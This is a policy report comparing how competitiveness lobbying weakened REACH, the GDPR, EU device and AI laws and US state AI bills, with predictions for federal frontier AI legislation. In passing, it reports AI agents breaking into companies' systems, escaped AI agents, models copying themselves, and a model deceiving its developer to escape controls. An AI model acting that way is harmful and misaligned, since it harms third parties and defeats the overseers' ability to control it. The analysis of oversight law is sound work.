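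Effects between countries are smaller. In a 2017 review of the research, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that strict environmental rules reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. The effects were small compared with other influences on location, such as wages, transport costs and closeness to customers. One reason may be that governments often exempt the industries most likely to leave, so these studies too measure the effects of rules that lawmakers have already softened.

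Product rules give companies less reason to move, because they also apply to imports. But the cost of complying is largely the same however much a firm sells, and research on French exporters has found that strict product standards abroad keep smaller firms out of a market more than larger ones. This fits the evidence on REACH, the GDPR and medical devices, where small firms complained most and large firms adapted or gained.

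The Porter hypothesis holds that strict rules can make firms more competitive. Paul Lanoie and colleagues tested it with a survey of about 4,200 factories in seven industrial countries. They found that stricter environmental policy led to more research, which improved business results, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the rules. Such surveys rely on managers' judgements and may miss gains that take many years. Still, they give lawmakers little reason to promise that a strict rule will pay for itself.

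### The forecasts compared

| Law | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Direct cost of €2.3 billion (Commission) | About €3 billion to €3.7 billion | Too low |
| REACH | Up to 2.35 million German jobs lost | No sign of such losses; the forecast concerned a stricter plan | Exaggerated |
| GDPR | Europe cut off from digital services | Large platforms stayed | Exaggerated |
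| GDPR | Less innovation and investment | Fewer new apps and deals; Google's clean-up explains part of the fall in apps | Partly borne out; size disputed |
| Medical Device Regulation | Years of delay under prior approval | Lawmakers rejected prior approval | Untestable |
| Medical Device Regulation | Loss of Europe's lead in new devices | High costs and more launches in the United States first, by manufacturers' accounts | Partly borne out, mainly through certification problems |
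| AI Act | No European language models | Mistral still develops them, under lighter rules than it feared | Exaggerated |
| AI Act | €31 billion over five years | High-risk duties have not begun | Not yet measurable |
| SB 1047 | Companies leave California | Vetoed | Untestable |
| SB 53 | Slower innovation | In force since January 2026 | Not yet measurable; direct cost probably low |

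## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A forecast can change a law even if it later turns out to be wrong. The table below compares the laws, giving for each the starting text for the comparison and a judgement of how well the evidence links the changes to competitiveness arguments.

| Law and starting text | Removed | Narrowed | Postponed or moved to a code | Kept | Strengthened | Evidence that competitiveness was the cause |
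|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, from the plan of 2001 and drafts of 2003 | Polymer registration; duty of care | Tests on new chemicals; data for 1–10 tonnes; safety reports | – | 1-tonne registration threshold | Search for safer alternatives | Strong for tests on new chemicals, indirect for low-volume data, weak elsewhere |
| GDPR, from the 2012 proposal | Imbalance of power | Consent; legitimate interests; breach reports; collective complaints; Commission's powers | – | – | Fines; foreign authorities' requests; reuse of data; small firms' records | Weak |
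| Medical devices, from the 2012 proposal; later dates from the 2017 law | – | Control of high-risk devices; products without a medical purpose | Start of the law; new certificates | Five-year certificates, so far | Notified bodies; compensation | Unproven for 2017, weak for the extensions |
| AI Act, from Parliament's 2023 text; high-risk filter from the 2021 proposal | – | Duties for all models; testing duties; threshold; open-source models; high-risk filter | Independent experts, to the code | – | Training summary; fines | Strong for the model duties, unproven for the filter |
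| AI Act amendment of 2026, from the 2024 law | – | AI literacy; registration; duties of mid-caps; machinery | High-risk duties | Model duties; medical devices | AI Office; ban on sexual images | Weak for the delay, good for mid-caps |
| SB 53, from SB 1047 as introduced | New regulator; release ban; shutdown | Threshold; standard of care; incident reports; fines | – | Whistleblower protection | Public safety plans | Likely for the whole law, weak clause by clause |
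| RAISE Act, from the bill passed in June 2025 | Release ban | Threshold; standard of care; fines | – | Safety plans; 72-hour reports | Supervisory office | Unproven |
| US federal bills, none adopted | Preemption; whistleblower protection | Federal office | – | Power to halt a model | – | Strong as the reason for proposing preemption, plausible for the lack of a vote |

Lawmakers narrowed clauses far more often than they removed them. Of the 51 clauses compared across the five EU laws and California's, they narrowed 23, removed 6, postponed 4, moved 1 to a code, strengthened 12 and left 5 unchanged. Competitiveness is among the best-supported causes for only 5 of the 34 clauses that were weakened or delayed: the testing threshold and the low-volume data in REACH, two of the AI Act's duties for model developers, and the relief for mid-caps. Workability is among the causes for 11 of the 34.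 The comparison covers clauses that people fought over, which are not a representative sample of any law.

### How lawmakers weakened duties

Counting the AI Act and its amendment as one, governments adopted six laws. The same few techniques recur in them.

| Form of change | Laws that show it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | All except medical devices | 5 |
| Exemption | REACH (polymers), medical devices (short-term implants), AI Act (open-source models) | 3 |
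| Self-assessment or an opinion in place of an authority's decision | Medical devices, AI Act | 2 |
| Later start date | Medical devices, AI Act | 2 |
| Detail moved to a code or specification | AI Act; medical devices, for products without a medical purpose | 2 |
| Reopening after adoption | Medical devices, AI Act, RAISE Act; GDPR amendments pending | 3 |

Thresholds are popular because negotiators can split the difference between two numbers, as they did with the GDPR's fines, and because they answer small firms' complaint about fixed costs. They also reduce opposition, since companies below the threshold have less to object to. Mistral could call the AI Act manageable partly because its models fell under the limit for the strictest duties. But size is a poor measure of danger, as the untested low-volume chemicals show.

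On a looser definition, five of the cases would count as self-assessment. Under the GDPR, a company judges whether a breach is risky enough to report. In California and New York, a company is accountable for its own safety plan, whereas the earlier bills would have banned dangerous releases. REACH is the exception, because its authorisation rules require true prior approval and lawmakers tightened them.

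Only two of the laws were postponed, and both depend on outside bodies being ready: notified bodies for devices and standards committees for high-risk AI. A company can comply with the GDPR or SB 53 by itself, and neither was postponed. REACH is an exception to this pattern, because it needed a new agency and still kept its registration deadlines.

### Which duties survive

Requirements that companies provide information usually survive in some form. Companies still register chemicals, report data breaches, document AI models and publish safety plans, though often less fully or less quickly than the first draft required. Of the six removed clauses, only the one on polymer registration required companies to provide information. The others set a standard of conduct, banned something, required a technical capability or created an authority.

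Duties also tend to survive into the final text when the cost falls on a few firms, especially large or foreign ones, as with REACH's authorisation rules, the GDPR's highest fines and the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes. In each case the opposition was small or its position was politically awkward to defend.

### Conditions that might explain the differences

Scandals during negotiations made laws stricter, but mainly in the clauses that the public could connect with the scandal, such as the GDPR's clause on foreign authorities after Snowden. The breast implant fraud led to tighter control of notified bodies but not to prior approval. American politics in 2026 does not fit this pattern well, because the House held no vote even after AI models broke into real companies' systems that summer. An alarming event can win support for a clause without leading party leaders to schedule the bill.

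Domestic champions mattered most in the AI Act, where France turned against binding model rules after Mistral appeared. The medical device law does not fit this pattern easily. Europe had thousands of small manufacturers and, by their own account, a lead over the United States, yet the 2017 law was stricter than the one it replaced. The industry had focused its opposition on prior approval.

A divided industry does not seem to be easier to regulate. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although AI companies were split, with Anthropic cautiously favouring the final bill and OpenAI and Meta opposing it. In research on many EU laws, Dür and colleagues compared 36 issues on which companies largely agreed with 55 on which they did not. Business did worse than citizen groups on both sets, by about 29 points on a 200-point scale of success where it was united and 21 where it was split. Proposals that unite companies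 probably also mobilise their opponents.

Heads of government have the most influence when they can block a bill alone. Newsom and Hochul could each veto a bill, and neither state's final law kept the ban on releasing dangerous models. The letter from Blair, Chirac and Schröder reached the Commission after it had started rewriting REACH. Merkel intervened in favour of the GDPR, so a leader's involvement doesn't always help industry. Preemption fits this pattern least well, because Trump backed it publicly but Congress left it out of the defence bill.

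Industry's gains also varied by institution, and came largely in places where outsiders see little, such as the Commission's redrafting of REACH, the Council, and California's appropriations committee. The European Parliament more often asked for stricter rules, but not always. In 2014 it offered companies looser treatment of pseudonymous data than governments would accept, and in December 2026 its health committee voted for a revision of the device rules that manufacturers preferred to the Council's version.

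These conditions also occur together. Champions, three national governments and closed meetings all played a part in the AI Act's model rules in the same month. Six laws are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, so each explanation above rests on the records of particular decisions rather than on correlations across cases.

### Research on lobbying across many laws

Political scientists have studied larger samples. Dür and colleagues studied 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed 95 Commission officials, who identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 companies, associations and other groups that had taken a position on them. The officials placed every position on a scale from 0 to 100. On tyre noise, for example, manufacturers were at 0 because they wanted no new limits, environmental groups were at 100, and the outcome was at about 75.

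On this measure, a group wins if the outcome is closer to its position than having no new law would have been. Citizen groups won 65% of the time and lost 12%, while business groups won 39% and lost 44%. Business did better where groups disagreed little, and better still where Parliament was only consulted and could not amend the law on equal terms with the Council. The researchers checked 251 of the positions against groups' written submissions and found close agreement. They claim to measure success, not influence.

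Klüver (2013), in *Lobbying in the European Union*, studied 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. She used software to compare the groups' submissions to Commission consultations, and added an online survey and data from EU databases. She found that a group's lobbying success depends less on its own strength than on how much information, citizen support and economic power its whole coalition supplies. EU institutions need the information because they are short of staff. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, notes that a member of Parliament typically has two advisers, a secretary and an intern to handle many complex bills.

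Klüver's result fits the cases well. Producers won their polymer exemption with support from German officials, while the chemical industry's narrower list for authorisation had no government backing and failed. Dür and colleagues, however, found a large difference between types of group, and they report that Klüver found none.

The most thorough study of the United States is *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They chose lobbyists from disclosure reports and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced a sample of 98 issues that reflects what Washington lobbyists work on, including the dull ones. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years. By the end, policy had not changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed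 substantially on 27.

A side's total resources barely correlated with its success, partly because rich groups faced other rich groups. The president's position mattered much more. In one statistical model, the chance that the existing policy would survive two years fell from 88% to 29% if the administration pushed for change. When an administration defended the existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24% to 6%. Trump's opposition to new federal duties on AI developers fits this pattern, but preemption is an exception.

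Baumgartner and colleagues also recorded which arguments people used. Car makers warned that fuel-economy standards would put American jobs at risk to the benefit of foreign ones, but arguments about feasibility were the most common. Nearly three quarters of the sides argued about whether a policy was feasible, and just over half about costs to companies or other private parties. The researchers think lobbyists prefer feasibility arguments because they speak to experts and want to look credible. This makes the causes in the table harder to interpret, because a company worried about rivals has good reason to talk about missing standards instead, and an official who agrees will record the missing standards as the reason.

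### Why the studies and the cases partly disagree

Dür and colleagues found that business usually loses, but the drafts of these laws show lawmakers cutting duties, often in ways that business had asked for. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring from different starting points.

Their own data illustrate this. On a scale from 0 (no new law) to 100 (the most regulation), the median business group stood at 27, the Commission's proposal at 70, the final law at 50 and citizen groups at 100. Compared with having no law, business gained only 4 points, because it was 27 points from its preferred position before and 23 after, while citizen groups gained 50. Compared with the Commission's proposal, business gained 20 points, since it started 43 points from its preferred position, and citizen groups lost 20. These medians cover many different issues and don't describe any real negotiation, but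 the reversal is clear. A study that compares drafts with the final law will tend to find that business won, while a study that starts from having no law will find that it lost overall.

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Contrary to popular opinion, business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, expected the GDPR to be weaker than the Commission's proposal but still not a success for business. Several clauses were weakened, as they expected, though the fines doubled. Hildén, however, compared the drafts and judged that business had often prevailed.

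The unit of study also differs. Officials could name at most three disputes per proposal, and they named 1.6 on average. Such a short list could easily omit questions like the legitimate interests of third parties, on which business did well. Since business does better on issues that get little attention, omitting them makes it look weaker than it was.

Opponents are also less likely to stop a proposal in the EU than in the United States. Of 125 Commission proposals from 2008, only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn by the time Dür and colleagues wrote. An industry that dislikes an EU proposal can therefore expect some kind of law and concentrates on changing the text. In Washington a bill will most likely not become law, so delaying it may be enough. This helps explain why competitiveness arguments affected the wording of laws in Brussels and the scheduling of bills in the House of Representatives.

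The pattern in Europe may have changed over time. Dür and colleagues attribute the defeats of business to the fact that the Commission, citizen groups and Parliament all wanted new rules. Under the simplification programme, the Commission itself proposes the cuts, so business now has it as an ally, while citizen groups defend existing law. The same theory would then predict that business wins more often. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act only partly fits this prediction, because Parliament and the Council made several of the cuts smaller.

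### What the selection of cases hides

These laws are few, well known and mostly European. Business tends to have less influence when a law attracts conflict and publicity, so the competitiveness argument might do better with quieter laws. Those laws are also less well documented, because fewer journalists and campaigners collect the lobbying letters.

Failed bills leave even less evidence. A vetoed bill like SB 1047 at least comes with a message from the governor, but a bill that a committee never takes up has no second draft to compare. If the competitiveness argument works mainly by stopping bills early, comparing drafts of adopted laws will miss its largest effect. It will also miss proposals that nobody writes. Baumgartner and his co-authors tried to include neglected issues by sampling from what lobbyists were working on, but they could not sample an issue that no lobbyist had needed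 to work on.

Drafters may also weaken a text before anyone outside sees it, as officials reportedly did when they dropped compulsory replacement of dangerous chemicals from the 2001 plan. Christou and Rashid report in *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union* that Klüver found information, citizen support and economic power had stronger effects while the Commission was writing a proposal than after it was published. Dür and colleagues accept that they could have missed early influence, but point out that business flatly opposed many proposals in their sample, which would be unlikely if industry had written them.

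Comparing a draft with the final law can also overstate the effect of competitiveness arguments. A drafter who expects hard bargaining may ask for more than they want, and the planned cuts will then look like concessions. The public record of these laws doesn't show how often that happened.

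## What the record predicts for frontier AI safety legislation

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three frontier AI bills, and each contains clauses like those lawmakers weakened in earlier laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the lightest. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act go much further, and Hashim and colleagues call them the strongest and most comprehensive so far.

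### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be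 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would probably include breaking into another company's computers during a test.

Its most unusual clause would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing new models, and maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most duties would start only after 18 months.

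The MONITOR Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Schiff will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have yet to introduce their draft. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any federal law needs either his consent or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### Seven predictions

The middle five predictions apply only if Congress passes a law with binding safety duties for frontier developers by the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgements because six adopted laws are too few to calculate frequencies from.

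| Prediction | Known by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes no law with binding safety duties for frontier developers in 2027 or before | End of 2027 | 70% |
| The strictest duties bind ten companies or fewer when they start | Start of the duties | 90% |
| Developers do not need the government's permission for each release | Adoption of the law | 70% |
| The government can order a halt to a dangerous model in an emergency | Adoption of the law | 85% |
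| The law neither sets nor authorises limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Adoption of the law | 75% |
| At least one duty that depends on government standards, evaluators or licensed verifiers starts later than the law says | The law's own start dates | 65% |
| California, New York or Illinois changes the duties in its frontier AI law | End of 2028 | 85% |

Two other patterns are not on the list. Technical detail often moves out of a law and into a code or standard, but the federal bills already leave most of it to regulators or verifiers, so this prediction could hardly fail. The idea that an incident strengthens a text only temporarily is left out because the main clauses that lawmakers tightened after the Snowden disclosures survived nearly three years of negotiation.

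### Whether Congress will pass a law

Most bills in Congress fail. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing advanced AI went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and the bill tracker Legisletter listed no later action in mid-2026 (*S. 2938*). Committees cleared 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

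The two sides also have incompatible minimum demands on preemption. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' rules. In September, a coalition of safety and consumer groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) that it would accept no less than binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Senate negotiators were then discussing a trade in which AI companies would accept a duty of care and a government power to block unsafe models in exchange for preemption of state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Since the November elections, Democrats have had less reason to accept this trade, and Republicans can still block a bill in the Senate.

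The best reason to doubt this prediction is the White House's change in position. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Baumgartner and colleagues found in their study of Washington lobbying that policy usually changed once the administration pushed for it. If Trump asks Congress for a frontier AI law, the 70% estimate will be much too high.

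### Who is covered and who gives permission

Five of the six adopted laws apply some duties only above a threshold, and the federal bills would have few companies to cover even without one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Supporters of thresholds say they help small firms. One supporter, quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, said that limiting the July bill to companies with large research budgets would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

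REACH is the counterexample, because the industry failed to raise its registration threshold above one tonne and the law covered thousands of companies. But chemical hazards were spread across many small producers, and no serious federal bill puts its strictest duties on small AI developers. The prediction is therefore fairly safe, and if it comes true it will be weak evidence of the effect of competitiveness arguments. Better evidence would be a threshold that rises during the negotiations.

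The prediction about permission is less certain. Prior approval disappeared from the EU's medical device rules, and the bans on releasing dangerous models disappeared from the California and New York bills. The wider debate moved the same way. CSIS notes that OpenAI once publicly advocated licensing for powerful models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

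REACH is again the best counterexample. It requires prior approval for the most dangerous substances, and lawmakers were able to make that requirement stricter partly because it covered few products. The MONITOR Act is closer to REACH than to the medical device rules, since a regulator would license about five companies rather than thousands. It would also write part of the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

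### The power to halt a model

Scandals have strengthened the clauses that people could connect with them. In American AI bills, the clause that people could connect with a scandal is the one granting the power to stop a model.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his co-sponsors presented a "kill switch" bill on 23 July 2026, the same week OpenAI's agents hacked another company (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). By December, every major frontier bill contained a similar power.

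There are two reasons for caution. First, California's legislators left SB 1047's shutdown requirement out of SB 53, although they did so before the incidents. Second, alarm alone does not bring a bill to a vote. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found in early September that members were busy with other matters while reports of escaped AI agents accumulated. But if a law does pass, its sponsors will find it hard to explain leaving out the shutdown power. Competitiveness arguments are more likely to narrow that power than remove it, for example by limiting how long orders last or requiring proof that the danger is imminent.

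### Limits on the growth of capabilities

None of the earlier laws limited how fast a technology could improve. The nearest precedent is the clause in SB 1047 that would have stopped developers from training some risky models, and legislators removed it within four months.

The competitiveness argument is strongest against this clause. Publishing a safety plan takes a leading laboratory little time, but a limit on growth is meant to slow the laboratory down and would not bind Chinese companies. There is also a serious argument that the clause is unworkable. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would apply when engineers use a coding agent to improve their training software, or when the agent runs the experiments and picks the best results. Lorica doubts that anyone could say what the ban prohibits without a definition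 that officials can enforce.

Some of the people whom the SAFE AI Act's limits would bind have asked for something similar. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. This is a smaller step than accepting limits now. A bill responding to the statement would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If the Act's limits are dropped, monitoring of this kind is the most likely replacement.

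### Late starts and reopened laws

The two laws the EU postponed both depended on bodies that were not ready, and all three federal bills have the same weakness. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI assess models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that this requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Private assessors would have to build their industry from nothing.

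A law can take effect on time even when preparation for it runs late. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on time although the code of practice was late, and REACH kept its registration deadlines. American officials, however, can delay a duty without new legislation by missing a rulemaking deadline or by not enforcing the rules. Duties that a company can meet on its own, such as reporting incidents, will probably start on time.

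State legislatures are more likely than Congress to reopen AI safety laws. New York amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, and California's SB 53 requires officials to recommend updates every year. On 7 December 2026, Californian lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would place a moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). REACH is a counterexample because its main duties have barely changed in twenty years.

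The EU reopened its laws mainly to reduce burdens, whereas the Californian package would add duties. A federal law would be harder to reopen for either purpose, because most amendments would need 60 votes in the Senate.

### The most exposed clauses

| Clause | Bill | Main argument against it | Likely weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | Loss of the lead over China; no agreed definition | Monitoring by CAISI |
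| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Delay to every model | Audits, with a power to block in emergencies |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI Act | Unpredictable cost; harm to open-source developers | A general duty of care |
| Evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI Act | Trade secrets; shortage of government experts | Private verifiers |
| Government safety standards | SAFE AI Act | Tests are immature | Voluntary standards |

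Industry groups have already objected to weaker versions of some of these clauses. NetChoice, a trade association, said the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act could endanger companies' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner. It would presumably object more strongly to officials working inside its members' offices. The same draft left CAISI to develop voluntary standards (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*), so negotiators have a text to fall back on.

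Liability provisions are vulnerable to weakening for a different reason, which is that nearly everyone accepts liability in general but few agree on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposal includes liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies, but only as a principle. A legislator could therefore support liability in public and still accept a standard that no injured party could meet in court.

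### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI laws would cover very few companies, and some of them are asking for rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the largest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Their support makes a law more likely, and their small number makes prior approval more practical, because an agency can get to know five companies well. Neither makes the law's content stricter. A company can ask for regulation in general but prefer a light version, as Hashim thinks Anthropic did with the draft bill it circulated in October. The companies also hold most of the knowledge about how to test their models. Klüver's research on EU lobbying found that supplying information was one of the main routes to influence, so the companies' advantage should be greatest when officials write the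 detailed rules.

Frontier AI also differs in that the rival is a state and the stakes are partly military. Chemical producers warned about lost jobs, but nobody argued that national defence required a weaker REACH. A government that fears losing its lead will not want to slow its own companies, so security concerns strengthen the case against limits on growth. But they weaken the case against testing and emergency powers, because a model that can break into computer networks also endangers the country that built it. The White House's change of mind after Mythos is consistent with this pattern. Security concerns therefore make the predictions about limits on growth and the power to halt models more certain than the European cases alone would, and the prediction about permission less certain.

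Capabilities also change faster than legislators work, as the AI Act's negotiators found when ChatGPT appeared. In the United States, *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act's seven-week development from a discussion draft as fast, but most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would then take 18 months to begin. By that time companies may have stopped selling the models that its drafters had in mind. This speed makes legislators more likely to leave details to officials and to reopen laws. A late start also matters more, because developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

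Finally, some of the harms feared from AI could not be undone. A regulator can recall a faulty implant, though too late for some patients, but may be unable to recall a model that has copied itself to other computers. Irreversibility did affect the law on chemicals, where ministers tightened the rules for substances that do not break down. But by then researchers had found such substances in people, while the worst harms from AI remain forecasts. Irreversibility therefore only slightly lowers confidence that approval will give way to audits.

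### Whether early concessions help

Supporters of compromise can point to California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed the weaker SB 53, which gave the state its first information about incidents and internal models. Just over fourteen months after he signed it, lawmakers were proposing much stricter rules. A law that companies have accepted may also be harder to repeal. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defended the same approach in Congress, saying he had backed the first federal draft in order to develop a better bill.

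Critics answer that legislators rarely restore provisions they gave up. The EU's supposedly temporary exemption for polymers is still in force. Hashim argues that a weak federal law could end the chance of passing a stronger one, and that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Bullock called the June 2026 draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

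Both accounts fit the evidence, and which one applies depends largely on whether a federal law preempts state law. California could improve a modest law because its legislature can amend it every year. Congress seldom passes a second law on a subject, so a concession there is likely to last. States can still fill the gap unless the federal law preempts them, in which case the concession applies nationwide. An early compromise is therefore much riskier in a federal law with preemption than in a state law.

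### Clauses that are harder to weaken

Drafters have tried several ways to keep a duty from losing its force, such as letting officials update the threshold that triggers it. A fixed computing limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. That is half the 10^26 limit in California's law, although the model would be just as dangerous. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, whereas the European Commission can move the AI Act's threshold in either direction.

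According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a Californian bill of 7 December would limit the share of computing power that laboratories can spend on self-improving AI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. The bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, so the law would not need a new threshold as models grow. However, a sixth laboratory could be nearly as advanced and face no limit.

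Fixed review dates are common but weak. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a testing programme within 90 days and a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360, with licensing among the options. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from an institute that warns of human extinction from AI, praises this deadline for pushing Congress to act. But a plan cannot make legislators vote, and the EU's review of polymers shows how long a promised decision can take. A duty that starts on a set date unless lawmakers cancel it is stronger, because it takes effect even if they do nothing.

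The SAFE AI Act's sponsors protect their bill in three other ways. Emergency powers would start almost at once, so the government could still act if the standards were delayed. Government staff would do the evaluations, so the law would not have to wait for a private verification industry to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five laboratories to cover. States could set stricter rules than the bill's, so opponents would gain less by weakening it. Maloy cited the freedom of Utah and other states to set their own safeguards as a reason for supporting the bill.

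*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the June 2026 federal draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, did not require actual harm, so companies would have had to report near misses. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which the state laws cover. Combining the two definitions would give officials earlier warning at little cost to companies, so competitiveness would be a weak argument against it.
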